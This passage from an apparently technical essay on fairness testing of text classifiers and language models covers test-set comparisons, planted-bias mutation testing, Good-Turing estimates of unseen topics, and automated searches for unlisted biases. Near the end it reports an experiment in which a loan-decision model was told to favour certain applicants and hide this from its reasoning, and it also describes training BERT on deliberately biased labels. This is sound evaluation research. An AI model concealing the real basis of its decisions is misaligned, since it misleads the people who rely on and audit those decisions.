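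| Sentiment analysis | about 0.68 | 0.990 |
| Answering questions | about 0.92 | 0.918 |

They conclude that CAFFE is better at finding fairness problems. However, they took METAL's results from the earlier publication instead of running it again, so the two columns differ in both the prompts and the rule for deciding what counts as a failure.

CAFFE compares the answers for two groups by latent semantic analysis, which estimates similarity from the words that tend to occur together, and counts any similarity below 0.9 as a failure. In Parziale and colleagues' own data for GPT-4o mini, this method flagged 75.05% of 10,858 test cases, while a measure based on BERT embeddings flagged at most 6.32% using the same answers. On Llama 2, the figures were 92.56% and less than 10%. Changing the similarity measure can thus make a bigger difference than the gap of about 0.6 between CAFFE and METAL.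 Testing whether CAFFE's prompts are better would require running both CAFFE's and METAL's prompts and applying the same rule to all the answers.

Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most cases, but a measure that flagged every case would be ideal by that criterion. They acknowledge that two different answers can both be appropriate. For example, one of their prompt pairs asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men, and a sensible model might well answer the two differently. Sending each prompt twice would show how often the measure flags differences unrelated to the group.

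Such a sensitive measure also leaves little room for one test set to score higher than another. In the toxicity task, GPT-4o mini failed 98.7% of CAFFE's test cases, so a better set could raise the failure rate by at most 1.3 percentage points.

*GenFair* compared sets of equal size. On GPT-4, GenFair had a detection rate of 73%, ordinary templates 54%, and the rebuilt ASTRAEA 39%. The order was the same on Llama 3. The diversity scores also put the methods in this order, but this is weak evidence that diversity helps, because two unrelated rankings of three methods would agree one time in six. The experiment also used only one reply per sentence, so it cannot separate bias from ordinary variation in a model's tone.

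### Planting biases on purpose

Nobody knows how many biases a real classifier has, so the tester cannot calculate what share of them a test set finds. One solution is to plant known biases in a classifier and see which ones the test set detects.

The idea comes from mutation testing, which Molinier, Temple and Perrouin (2024) explain in *FairPipes*. Programmers make copies of a program, called mutants, and put a small fault into each. A test set "kills" a mutant if at least one test gives a different result from the original program. For example, a mutant of the earlier refund program, which refuses orders more than 30 days old, might refuse them from day 30 onwards. Tests with orders 10 and 40 days old would miss this fault, but a test with an order exactly 30 days old would find it. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) notes that researchers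 commonly use mutation testing to compare other criteria for judging tests. For a fairness test, the score is:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{planted biases found}}{\text{biases planted}}$$

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can find them, and the tester should leave them out of the denominator. The tester should also exclude test cases that fail on the original classifier, because the planted bias did not cause those failures. *DeepMutation* (2018), which adapted the method to neural networks, likewise uses only the tests that the original passes.

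Suppose the tester has a classifier that passes all their test cases and scores every sentence above 0.3. They make seven copies, each altered to lower the score of the Sikh version by 0.3 in one kind of sentence. They then compare two sets of 15 test cases. The first is the earlier set, which reaches all 31 pairs of topic, form and sentiment. The second has only active sentences, including one about a scarf, and reaches 17 of the pairs.

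| Sentences affected by the planted bias | Active sentences only | Every pair |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences about dress | found | found |
| Positive sentences about worship | found | found |
| All passive sentences | missed | found |
| Reported speech about money | missed | found |
| Negative passive sentences about dress | missed | missed |
| Sentences with the word "scarf" | found | missed |
| Sentences with "SIKH" in capitals | no effect | no effect |

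The last bias has no effect because the classifier converts all text to lower case before scoring it. That leaves six planted biases, so the active sentences score 3/6 (50%) and the set with every pair scores 4/6 (67%). The set with higher coverage finds one more bias at equal size, but that difference is far too small to prove that higher coverage helps.

The choice of planted biases can also decide the result. If the tester plants only biases that depend on a single pair of values, a set that covers every pair will automatically score 100%. If all the planted biases depend on particular garments, a set with more garments will score higher. It is better to have the biases chosen by someone who doesn't know which measure is being tested and who can draw on real complaints about unfair treatment.

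With a rule that subtracts 0.3, the tester knows exactly which sentences are affected. A bias learned from examples is more realistic. To plant one, the tester could train a copy of the classifier on messages in which praise for Sikh assistants' clothes is labelled "negative". The copy might also start to score messages about Sikh people's work or Muslims' clothes more negatively, so the tester has to check what it has learned before counting this as a single bias.

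### Existing experiments with planted bias

In their 2023 paper, *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki planted bias in text classifiers to compare scoring rules rather than test sets. They trained copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using 30,000 examples for each copy. Half the examples had correct labels. The other half had wrong labels, and the share of these that matched a gender stereotype rose from 0% for the first copy to 100% for the last. For instance, a stereotyped label might mark "The woman is playing tennis" as following from "The nurse is playing tennis".

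An existing bias score, which counts every answer except "neutral" as biased, had a correlation of −0.263 with the planted share in English. A new score that counts mainly stereotyped answers had a correlation of 0.999. The old score failed because it does not distinguish between kinds of wrong answer, and all the copies learned roughly the same number of wrong answers.

This result is not clear-cut, for two reasons. Anantaprayoon and colleagues made the wrong examples that were supposed to be free of bias by swapping the stereotyped labels, so those examples teach a model that nurses are men, which a test that compares groups would also count as bias. The test sentences also used the same small set of occupations as the training examples, and they acknowledge that almost any method might reach a near-perfect correlation in such a narrow setting.

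*Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples* (2023) uses a similar approach for language models before they are adapted to a task. It trains models on controlled amounts of text about men and women, then checks which bias measures rank the models correctly.

The comparison should include the unaltered classifier because fairness metrics can indicate bias even when none has been added. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) added known biases to datasets and calculated several fairness metrics for models trained on them. Most metrics barely changed when the labels were biased. In an experiment where the true outcomes differed between groups, all of them also showed significant bias in the dataset with no added bias. Without that dataset, the same results could have been mistaken for successful detection of the added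 bias.

Most work on mutation and fairness uses tabular data and has a different purpose. Molinier and colleagues changed the test data instead of the models, for example by shuffling people's sex or race between rows or adding a value that had not occurred before. In 53,900 runs with seven types of model and three datasets, the changes affected perceptrons (simple neural networks) most and support vector machines hardly at all. These results describe how sensitive the models are, not how good a test set is. *Fairness Adequacy Test For Machine Learning System* (Akinola, 2025) similarly alters features such as race or gender to see how a model's output changes. Chen and colleagues also list Fairea, a 2021 method that mutates a model's behaviour to compare ways of reducing bias.

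None of these experiments involved planting several biases in a text classifier and counting how many a set of test sentences finds. The tester at the complaints desk can do this with little computation, using rules like those in the example. The classifier scores the pool of 360 test cases (1,440 sentences) only once, and the tester then plants each bias by subtracting 0.3 from some of the stored scores. A spreadsheet is enough to try 100 planted biases on each of the 60 random sets.

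## Deciding when to stop and estimating what was missed

A tester who generates sentences with a language model can always ask for more, so they need a rule for when to stop. The simplest approach is to count what each batch adds. Suppose the tester at the complaints desk generates 50 sentences at a time and notes which concept terms appear:

| Sentences so far | Different concept terms | New in this batch |
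|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 31 | 9 |
| 150 | 35 | 4 |
| 200 | 37 | 2 |
| 250 | 38 | 1 |
| 300 | 38 | 0 |

Plotting the second column against the first gives a saturation curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Saturation is the point where further sentences add almost nothing new by a chosen measure. By this measure, the tester could stop after about 250 sentences.

The answer depends on what is counted. The first batch probably included all three sentence forms, but the number of distinct words would still be rising after 300 sentences, because vocabulary keeps growing with the amount of text. The order of the sentences also matters. If one batch is mostly about coats, the curve flattens for a while and then rises again. Averaging the curve over many random orders removes this effect.

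### CAFFE's stopping rule

Parziale and colleagues use saturation to decide how many prompts their generator, CAFFE, should write about each stereotype. After every new prompt, they calculate the entropy per token of all the prompts so far:

$$h_N = \frac{H(T_N)}{|T_N|} \qquad H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

T_N is the set of tokens (roughly, words) in the first N prompts, counting repeats, |T_N| is the number of tokens, and p_w is the fraction of them that are the word w. The entropy H is high if a text uses many different words about equally often. Parziale and colleagues divide H by |T_N| to get h, because longer texts have higher entropy even when they are mostly repetition. Generation stops once h has increased by less than 0.02 bits three times in a row.

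They report that the median number of prompts needed was 11 to 12, depending on the type of bias, and the mean was about ten, so they fixed the number at 12. With 1,508 stereotypes and four kinds of request, such as questions and recommendations, this makes 72,384 pairs of prompts.

The printed formula does not lead to these numbers. Suppose every prompt has ten words and no word ever occurs twice, so that each prompt is as new as it could possibly be:

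| Prompts | Words | Entropy (bits) | Entropy per token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.32 | 0.332 | |
| 2 | 20 | 4.32 | 0.216 | −0.116 |
| 3 | 30 | 4.91 | 0.164 | −0.053 |
| 4 | 40 | 5.32 | 0.133 | −0.031 |

Entropy per token falls every time, because the number of words doubles from 10 to 20 while the entropy rises by only one bit. A fall counts as a gain of less than 0.02, so the rule stops at the fourth prompt, the earliest it can. It would also stop there if all four prompts were identical.

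Parziale and colleagues mention a "corrected" entropy without naming the correction. The common Miller-Madow correction gives 0.397, 0.250, 0.187 and 0.151 in this example, so the values still fall. Their program may have used the size of the change and ignored its sign, in which case the rule would stop at the eighth prompt, again before any word repeats. It may instead have used the total entropy. The discrepancy remains unresolved because the paper does not make clear which quantity the program calculated.

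Even with a working formula, 12 prompts would not be enough for every stereotype, because a median of 12 means that up to half the stereotypes in that category needed more. The paper's summary, however, states that entropy consistently levelled off within 12 prompts. The 0.02 threshold also comes from research on splitting words into smaller units, which has little to do with how many prompts a fairness test needs.

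*SCOPE* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the same research group, starts from the same 1,508 stereotypes and four kinds of request but contains 120,640 pairs. That works out at 20 pairs per combination rather than 12, and 20 was the upper limit in the CAFFE experiment. The SCOPE paper gives no stopping rule, and it describes ten prompts for each of the two groups, which would make only ten pairs per combination.

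A simpler method is to count the new words, or preferably the new concept terms, that each prompt adds. In the example, every prompt adds ten new words, so the tester would be right to continue. But more prompts about one stereotype will not cover a second one. SCOPE has a question about how ease of employment affects men and a counterpart about women, and twenty versions of that question would still cover only employment.

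### Estimating the topics not yet seen

A saturation curve shows whether new topics are still turning up, but not how many remain. Statistical methods for estimating this come from codebreaking and ecology. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces one of them to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Good published the work in 1953.

Suppose the tester draws 500 messages at random from the complaints log and assigns each to one topic. They find 60 topics, of which 20 occur once, 10 occur twice and the other 30 occur more often. The missing mass is the probability that the next message is about a topic not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of topics seen once, f₁, divided by the number of messages, n:

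$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{20}{500} = 4\%$$

This works because each message in the sample can be held out and treated as the next to arrive. For 20 of the 500 messages, none of the other 499 is about the same topic, so the held-out message was on a new topic 4% of the time.

The estimate does not show how many topics are missing, since 4% of messages could be about two new topics or two hundred. For this, ecologists use Chao1, a formula that the statistician Anne Chao proposed in 1984. It also uses the number of topics seen twice, f₂:

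$$\text{topics} \geq 60 + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 60 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 10} = 80$$

At least 20 topics are therefore missing. If there are exactly 20, each accounts for 0.2% of messages on average. The formula is about right if the rare topics are all equally rare, but if some are much rarer than others, the true number is higher, possibly much higher, because a topic that occurs once in 100,000 messages will almost never appear in a sample of 500.

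The tester has seen the topics of about 96% of messages, but at most about 75% of all topics. The retailer gets 40,000 messages a year, so about 1,600 of them will be on topics the tester hasn't seen. The share of topics seen also matters, because a missed topic that comes up in one message in 20,000 adds only 0.005% to the missing mass, even if it is the topic on which the classifier is most unfair.

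A topic seen only once is not well covered either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these ideas to deployed machine learning systems, therefore extends the missing mass to include situations with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. In the tester's sample, the estimated probability that the next message is about a topic seen exactly once is 2f₂/n, which is also 4%. About 8% of future messages would be about topics for which the tester has at most one example.

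### How accurate the estimates are

Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the typical error. Using the observed counts in place of the expected ones, it is:

$$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2f_2}{n} + \frac{f_1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{f_1}{n}\right)\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 + 0.0384}{500}} \approx 1.25\%$$

Two such errors in each direction give an approximate range of 1.5% to 6.5%. A strict guarantee, which holds for any distribution of topics, is much weaker. For a sample of 500, the version quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) places the true value within 23 percentage points of the estimate with 95% confidence. Getting within two points would take about 64,000 messages, more than the desk receives in a year.

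Most of the error in the Good-Turing estimate is random. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, cite a limit on the systematic part, which is at most 0.4 percentage points for 500 messages. They also wrote a program that searches for a better formula for each sample. The formulas it found had about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error, so the typical error was about a tenth smaller. A tester could get about the same improvement by reading another hundred or so messages.

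Whether those messages are worth reading depends on how many new topics they would reveal. The naturalist Corbet faced a similar question in the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016, *Estimating the number of unseen species*). He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and wanted to know how many new species he would catch in another two years. Good and Toulmin later estimated this by alternately adding and subtracting the counts: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which comes to 75 new species.

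For a further sample that is t times the size of the first, the formula becomes:

$$\text{new topics} \approx t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

For another 100 messages, t is 0.2. The first term is 4, the second subtracts 0.4, and the rest are tiny, so the tester can expect between three and four new topics. That seems worthwhile if reading the messages takes an hour or two.

The formula works only until the new sample is as large as the original, when t is 1. For another six years of trapping, t is 3, and the last term for Corbet's butterflies is about 86 million species. Orlitsky and colleagues developed versions that stay accurate for larger values of t, but they also proved that no method can predict accurately beyond a limit on t that grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, so we can't use 500 messages to predict what the next million will contain.

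### Software testing as a search for species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these estimators into software testing. It dealt with fuzzers, which run software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find security flaws. After a week of fuzzing, a tester might know that 60% of a program's branches have run, but not whether the rest are reachable or how much another week would add. Böhme noticed that ecologists face the same problem when they sample insects in a rain forest. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and the program's behavior on that input, such as following a particular path, corresponds to the insect's species.

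To test the idea, he ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. This result was uncertain beforehand because AFL doesn't draw its inputs independently, but concentrates on variants of inputs that have already led to something new.

Böhme also responds to the old objection that no amount of testing without a failure justifies confidence in a program. If a fuzzer can detect every flaw it triggers and has found none, the missing mass is an upper bound on the probability that its next input will reveal one. This bound applies only to inputs that the fuzzer would generate, but an attacker can choose other inputs, and a customer can write a complaint that no test generator would produce.

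*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that a species can be a mutant from mutation testing instead of a program path, and that the estimate then gives the number of mutants the tests could eventually detect. In a fairness test, a species could be a topic, a concept term or a distinct cause of failure.

More recently, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) questioned such estimates in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*. They argue that nobody has properly checked the estimates on large programs, because the true number of reachable branches is unknown. They also doubt that the estimators' assumptions hold for real software. They plan to study 12 estimators, partly on artificial programs where the number of reachable branches is known, but the paper reports no results yet.

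A fairness tester can also copy a check on whether the estimate is reliable. Some estimators count how many time intervals each branch appears in, and the length of the interval, such as 15 minutes or an hour, is arbitrary. If changing the length changes the estimate substantially, the estimate is unreliable. The tester at the complaints desk could group messages by day and then by week, count the days or weeks in which each topic appears, and compare the two estimates. Unlike the simpler formulas, this method also allows for messages about several topics at once, such as a late delivery and a rude driver.

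Researchers have used the same estimators on language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much a model knows, such as how many theorems, beyond what its answers have shown. It uses a smoothed estimator because the ordinary Good-Turing estimate varies too much from sample to sample. *Forking* (2026) applies Good-Turing to a model's training text to predict how often a familiar passage will continue in a way that the text did not contain. The estimates were correctly lower for passages seen more often, but they were too low overall. Underestimating is more dangerous for a tester than overestimating, because it would lead them to stop too early.

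### No failures in 300 test cases

The same reasoning applies to failures. Suppose the tester draws 300 messages about assistants at random, writes each for all four religious groups, and finds that no test case fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

If 300 test cases produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of test cases. With 30 cases the limit is about 10%, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

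A low overall failure rate can hide a severe bias. If only 0.5% of messages about assistants mention clothes, a classifier that fails on all of them and no others has a failure rate of 0.5%. It would pass all 300 test cases 22% of the time, and the conclusion that its failure rate is below 1% would be true. A tester worried about bias related to clothes should therefore draw 300 messages that mention them, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate for that topic alone.

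The rule does not apply to the 30 plain sentences, because the tester wrote one for each combination instead of drawing them at random. The results on these sentences show whether the classifier fails on them, not how often it fails on customers' messages. Ten rewordings of each would not help much either. If rewordings nearly always pass or fail together, the 300 sentences give little more information than 30, and the limit is close to 10%.

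The tester also has to fix the number of test cases in advance, because someone who keeps testing until 300 pass in a row will eventually succeed. With a true failure rate of 1%, this takes about 1,900 test cases on average. Dismissing each failure as an invalid test case and restarting the count has the same effect.

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* provides a similar guarantee for language models. Its method, LLMCert-B, samples sets of prompts that differ in the demographic group they mention and calculates bounds on the probability that the model's responses are unbiased. The bounds hold with high confidence, but only for the distribution the prompts come from.

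### Three assumptions

All these calculations assume that the draws are independent, that the source is stable and that people agree on the categories. Small violations can change the results a great deal, as four versions of the tester's sample show:

| Version of the sample | Topics seen | Once | Twice | Missing mass | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 10 | 4% | 80 |
| Every message stored twice | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 60 |
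| Ten topics seen once merged into common ones | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2% | 55 |
| Five topics seen twice each split into two | 65 | 30 | 5 | 6% | 155 |

In the second row, every message in the log is duplicated. No topic occurs only once, so both formulas indicate that nothing is missing, although the tester has learned nothing new. Real logs contain milder duplication, such as a customer sending the same complaint three times. Sentences that a language model writes in a single reply are not independent either, since the model generates each one based on the text before it.

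Discouraging repetition causes the opposite error. If a tester asks a model for 50 different topics, each occurs once, so the estimated missing mass is 100%. BTC-SAM has this problem because it rules out repeated concept terms, and LACES has it because participants saw earlier entries and had to add new ones. Both are sensible ways to build a list, but they lose the repeat counts that the estimators need. To get both a list and usable counts, a tester can make separate requests with the same prompt and save every answer before removing repeats.

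A source is stable if the probability of each topic stays the same. Messages from July will contain few complaints about Christmas opening hours, so an estimate based on them is wrong for December. If the retailer starts selling children's clothes, the old estimate no longer applies. A source also changes when it is a language model that gets updated, or a generator that starts to concentrate on words that have already caused failures, as ASTRAEA does in its second phase. The rule of three also requires the classifier to stay the same, so the 300 passes no longer apply once the retailer retrains it, because they came from the old version.

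The last two rows of the table show how the choice of categories changes the estimates. One person may treat coats and scarves as a single topic, while another may separate them. Splitting five topics raises the Chao1 estimate from 80 to 155, but the missing mass only from 4% to 6%, so the missing mass is the safer figure to report. The tester should also have two people sort the same messages independently and calculate both estimates for each person's categories. The rule of three depends similarly on how failure is defined, since 300 test cases that all pass with a threshold of 0.2 may include dozens that fail at 0.05.

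### When the generator runs out of ideas

Even when all three assumptions hold, the result can mislead, because the estimates describe the source of the sentences and not the bias domain. Suppose the tester asks a language model 300 separate times for a complaint about a shop assistant. The model writes about slow service, rudeness, refunds, wrong prices and closed tills, and the rarest topic comes up 12 times. The saturation curve is flat, Good-Turing gives a missing mass of 0%, and Chao1 estimates five topics in total.

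These estimates are probably close to correct for the generator, whose next complaint will almost certainly be about one of the same five topics. But the sample of real messages contained 60 topics. The plateau shows that the model no longer produces new topics from this prompt.

Fuzzers have the same weakness. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) points out that a fuzzer stuck in one region of a program finds no new bugs, just like one that has found them all. If the number of bugs is finite, the average rate at which any fuzzer, good or bad, finds new ones also approaches zero in the long run. Liyanage and colleagues likewise reject treating the level at which coverage flattens as the maximum, because each new behaviour can be exponentially harder to find than the last.

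The tester can change the request to check whether a plateau comes from how the generator was prompted rather than from full coverage of the domain. For example, they might ask the same model for a complaint that mentions something a Sikh assistant is wearing. If it immediately writes about turbans and bracelets, it could already produce these topics, but the original prompt made them very unlikely. Generating 3,000 sentences with that prompt instead of 300 would probably have added less coverage than this one request.

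Comparing the generator's output with another source gives a rough estimate of how much it misses. If the tester samples 100 real messages about assistants and 30 are about topics the generator never produced, the generator misses about 30% of real messages, give or take nine percentage points, regardless of its saturation curve. An estimate based on a log of real messages also leaves out anything people chose not to send, such as the complaints of a Sikh customer who stopped writing because nobody ever replied.

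## Searching for biases that nobody listed

Suppose the retailer's classifier also gives a message a lower score if it mentions that the assistant has a foreign accent. Accents are not on the tester's list, so this is an unlisted bias. The 30 plain test cases never mention an accent, yet they cover 120 of 120 combinations. Coverage would stay at 100% even if the bias disappeared or became ten times worse, because both numbers in the fraction come from the list. It would fall only if someone added accents to the list.

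Good-Turing and Chao1 do not help here, because they estimate how many topics in a source of sentences have not yet been seen. A tester might see accents mentioned in one message in 20 and still not suspect that mentioning them affects the score.

### Proposing factors and testing each one

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, describe an automated search for such factors. They built it for language models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview a job applicant. At the complaints desk, it would work like this:

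1. A program sorts real messages into ten clusters by meaning and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads these 30 messages and proposes factors that might sway a biased reader, such as an accent or spelling mistakes. It does not see the classifier's scores.
3. For each factor, the model writes one instruction for adding it to a message and one for removing it. A second model follows both instructions on hundreds of messages, which gives two versions of each.
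4. A third model checks up to 100 of these pairs. If fewer than 75% are free of other important changes, the program drops the factor.
5. The classifier labels both versions of every message, and a statistical test shows whether the factor shifts the labels in one direction.

The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores every message whose two versions get the same label. Suppose the tester adds "with a foreign accent" to 400 messages about assistants and "with a local accent" to copies of the same messages:

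| | Local version negative | Local version positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreign version negative** | 290 | 30 |
| **Foreign version positive** | 10 | 70 |

The label differs for 40 messages. If the kind of accent made no difference on average, about 20 of these would go each way. Instead, the foreign version is the negative one in b = 30 cases and the local version in c = 10:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(30 - 10)^2}{40} = 10$$

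A value this high would occur by chance about 0.16% of the time. The foreign accent raises the share of negative labels from 75% to 80%.

That would be convincing if accents were the only factor tested. But if the tester tries 60 factors that have no effect, about three will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 limit by the number of factors tested. The accent result is significant if 20 factors were tested, when the limit is 0.0025, but not if 60 were, when it is about 0.0008. If another 400 messages gave the same proportions, χ² would be 20 and the p-value would be well below both limits.

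The search starts with 200 messages and doubles the number at each stage. Repeated checking makes false positives more likely, so the early limits are much stricter. A factor with a final limit of 0.05 would need a p-value below 0.0001 to count as significant after a quarter of the messages. The program also drops factors that are very unlikely to reach significance. Together, these rules cut the cost by about a third.

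McNemar's test detects only an average shift in one direction. If a foreign accent makes the classifier rate complaints as more negative and praise as more positive, b and c could both be 20, and χ² would be zero despite 40 changed labels. Like an overall failure rate, the test can also miss a severe bias in rare situations. If only five messages in the sample mention clothes and the classifier labels only the Sikh version negative in all five, the p-value is still 0.06. The tester should repeat the test within each topic and compare scores as well as labels where scores are available.

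### Results from seven language models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loan applications and university admissions, looking for factors that change a decision without appearing as a reason in the model's written reasoning. The table shows in how many of the models they found such an effect.

| Factor | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5 | 5 | 3 |
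| Race, ethnicity or religion | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Fluency in Spanish | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proficiency in English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal writing | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. Earlier researchers, working by hand with the same CVs, had found the gender and race effects in hiring.

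The search is less open-ended than it looks. Of its 52 detections, 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, which most testers would have listed anyway. The prompt also gives the proposing model a strong hint by mentioning protected attributes as an example of what to look for. The other six detections, in the last three rows of the table, are better evidence that a search can add biases to a tester's list.

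Arcuschin and colleagues removed some effects because the model's responses openly cited them as reasons. In hiring, good English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but they excluded this effect because 79% of the relevant responses cited good English as a reason. An ordinary classifier, such as a sentiment classifier, gives no reasons, so a tester would not need this filter and would keep such effects.

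Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether fair or not, so someone has to judge whether each shift they find is fair. Fluency in Spanish, for example, is a real skill, but the job description did not ask for it. In a follow-up with four other models, Spanish had the largest effect in three, while French and German had little effect. That suggests ethnic associations play a part, but none of these results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. At the complaints desk, a formal message might get a higher score because it is milder, or because the classifier favours educated customers.

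The search can find only factors that the model proposes, and those depend on the messages it is given. A factor that occurs in 1% of messages has a 26% chance of appearing among 30 random messages and a 95% chance among 300. Giving the model more messages is cheap, since proposing factors cost only $1.19 of the experiment's $5,043. However, each additional factor needs testing and makes the correction for multiple tests stricter.

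The quality check removed 167 of the 257 hiring factors before the test. Age was one of them, because the older versions of the CVs also had more experience. If a report lists only the detected biases, readers could conclude that age had no effect. The tester should also publish the rejected factors and try to write better pairs by hand for the important ones, for example by changing only a date of birth.

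A single run is also unreliable. In five runs on the loan task with one model, the search found a gender effect every time, effects of English proficiency and formal writing four times, and an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. Combining several runs reduces these chance misses, but the search will still miss factors that the proposing model never generates.

### Other open-ended searches

Instead of searching for new factors, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, fix the groups and search for topics. One language model writes questions such as a request for help from a male or female company founder. The model under test answers each version three times, and a judge model rates the answers:

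$$\text{fitness} = \text{bias} \times \frac{6 - \text{relevance}}{5} \times \frac{6 - \text{acknowledgement}}{5} \times (1 - 0.5 \times \text{refusal})$$

The first three ratings run from 1 to 5, and refusal from 0 to 1. If the answers differ strongly (4) and nothing justifies or acknowledges the difference (1 and 1), the fitness is 4. If the group is instead highly relevant to the question (5), as it can be in medicine, the fitness falls to 0.8. Topics with high fitness get more questions in the next round. The search reserves part of its budget for new topics and gives fewer questions to topics that keep recurring, so that it does not keep producing variations on one problem.

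This method carries over well to classifiers. The gap between the scores for two groups can replace the judge's bias rating, and a classifier's output contains no acknowledgements or refusals. The tester could start with religion and let the search move from dress to food, travel or names. They would still need to remove invalid test cases, because a search for large gaps also selects faulty comparisons. Staab and colleagues collected about 900 questions for six models and three attributes, and kept 407 after checking them by hand. The failure rate on such a set is a poor estimate of how often a classifier fails in use, because the search selects test cases that produce failures. The method also cannot discover a new group.

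In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) looked for stereotypes by having language models write more than 29,000 short stories about pairs of characters in 87 locations. They then used another model to extract descriptions such as "nervous" or "struggles to communicate". For most groups, they found several hundred descriptions that occurred more often with that group than with others.

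Many of these associations may be weak or accidental. A description counts as distinctive for a religion if it is more common for that religion than for the religion with the fewest mentions, so three of four religions can qualify for the same description. The significance threshold is p = 0.05 for each description, so about 50 of 1,000 unrelated descriptions could pass by chance.

A classifier does not write stories, so the tester cannot use this method on it directly, but the descriptions can supply concept terms for test cases. If stories about Sikh characters often show them struggling to communicate, the tester can write a test case about an assistant who explained a refund badly. Because the association comes from the model that wrote the stories, the tester has to run the test case to find out whether the classifier makes the same association.

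An open-set benchmark is less useful for testing a classifier. *Open-DeBias* (Rani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents *OpenBiasBench*, which used a language model to propose possible biases from 150,000 photo captions. After cleaning, the benchmark has 473,602 multiple-choice questions in 31 categories, including weather, season and meal time. One question asks about the weather in "Woman under a pink umbrella in the city", where the correct answer is "unknown". A model that answers "rainy" is guessing about the weather rather than showing a social prejudice. Rani and colleagues call a category unseen if they did not use it to train their method for reducing bias, but every unseen category is still on the published benchmark's fixed list of 31.

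Two searches are closer to text classification because they examine programs that judge texts. *BiasScope* (2026) starts with known biases of language models that compare two answers. It alters answers to trigger these biases, prompts the judging model to explain its mistakes, and uses a second model to identify any new bias behind them. Further tests determine which new biases to keep. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examines reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training. It used 50 pairs of scored answers to derive six possible biases, including preferences for redundant detail and prestigious language. Training on examples that targeted these biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks, which suggests that at least some of the six were real.

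Both searches use the judgements of the program under test, while the model that proposes biases in Arcuschin and colleagues' method is given only the inputs. A tester could also use the classifier's judgements, by collecting messages on which the classifier and a human reader disagree and asking a language model what those messages have in common. The statistical test should then use a second set of messages, because a pattern found in one set will always fit that set.

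### BTC-SAM's "previously unseen biases"

Kardkovács and colleagues claim that BTC-SAM gives better coverage than simpler prompts "even for previously unseen biases". They count age, disability and sexual orientation as unseen because the examples in their prompts covered only gender (three examples), religion (two) and nationality (one).

The generator worked without examples. The average detection rate was 16.2% for the three unseen types and 12.4% for the three types with examples. These averages combine very different biases, but they provide no evidence that the lack of examples reduced detection.

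However, "unseen" has a narrow meaning here. The tester still named the type of bias and the groups, so the language model had to supply only the stereotypes, many of which were almost certainly in its training text. Kardkovács and colleagues designed the first step of BTC-SAM to use what the model had learned about discrimination and stereotypes. They give the kippah and the turban as examples of newly uncovered stereotypes, although both are well known.

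The result shows that a tester can request familiar kinds of bias without writing new examples. A harder test would use a prejudice that is missing from the language model's training text, such as a rumour about one local community that began last month. A classifier retrained on recent messages could learn this prejudice, but a language model trained before then could not have learned it.

### Hiding a bias from the search

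Researchers can use planted biases to evaluate a search method as well as a test set. For each of 20 factors, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model making loan decisions to favour applicants with a certain feature, or those with its opposite, and to keep this out of its reasoning. The search found 34 of these 40 hidden biases. In the other six cases, the effect was significant, but the program wrongly classified the factor as mentioned in the model's reasoning. The same test would have found all 40 in a classifier without written reasoning.

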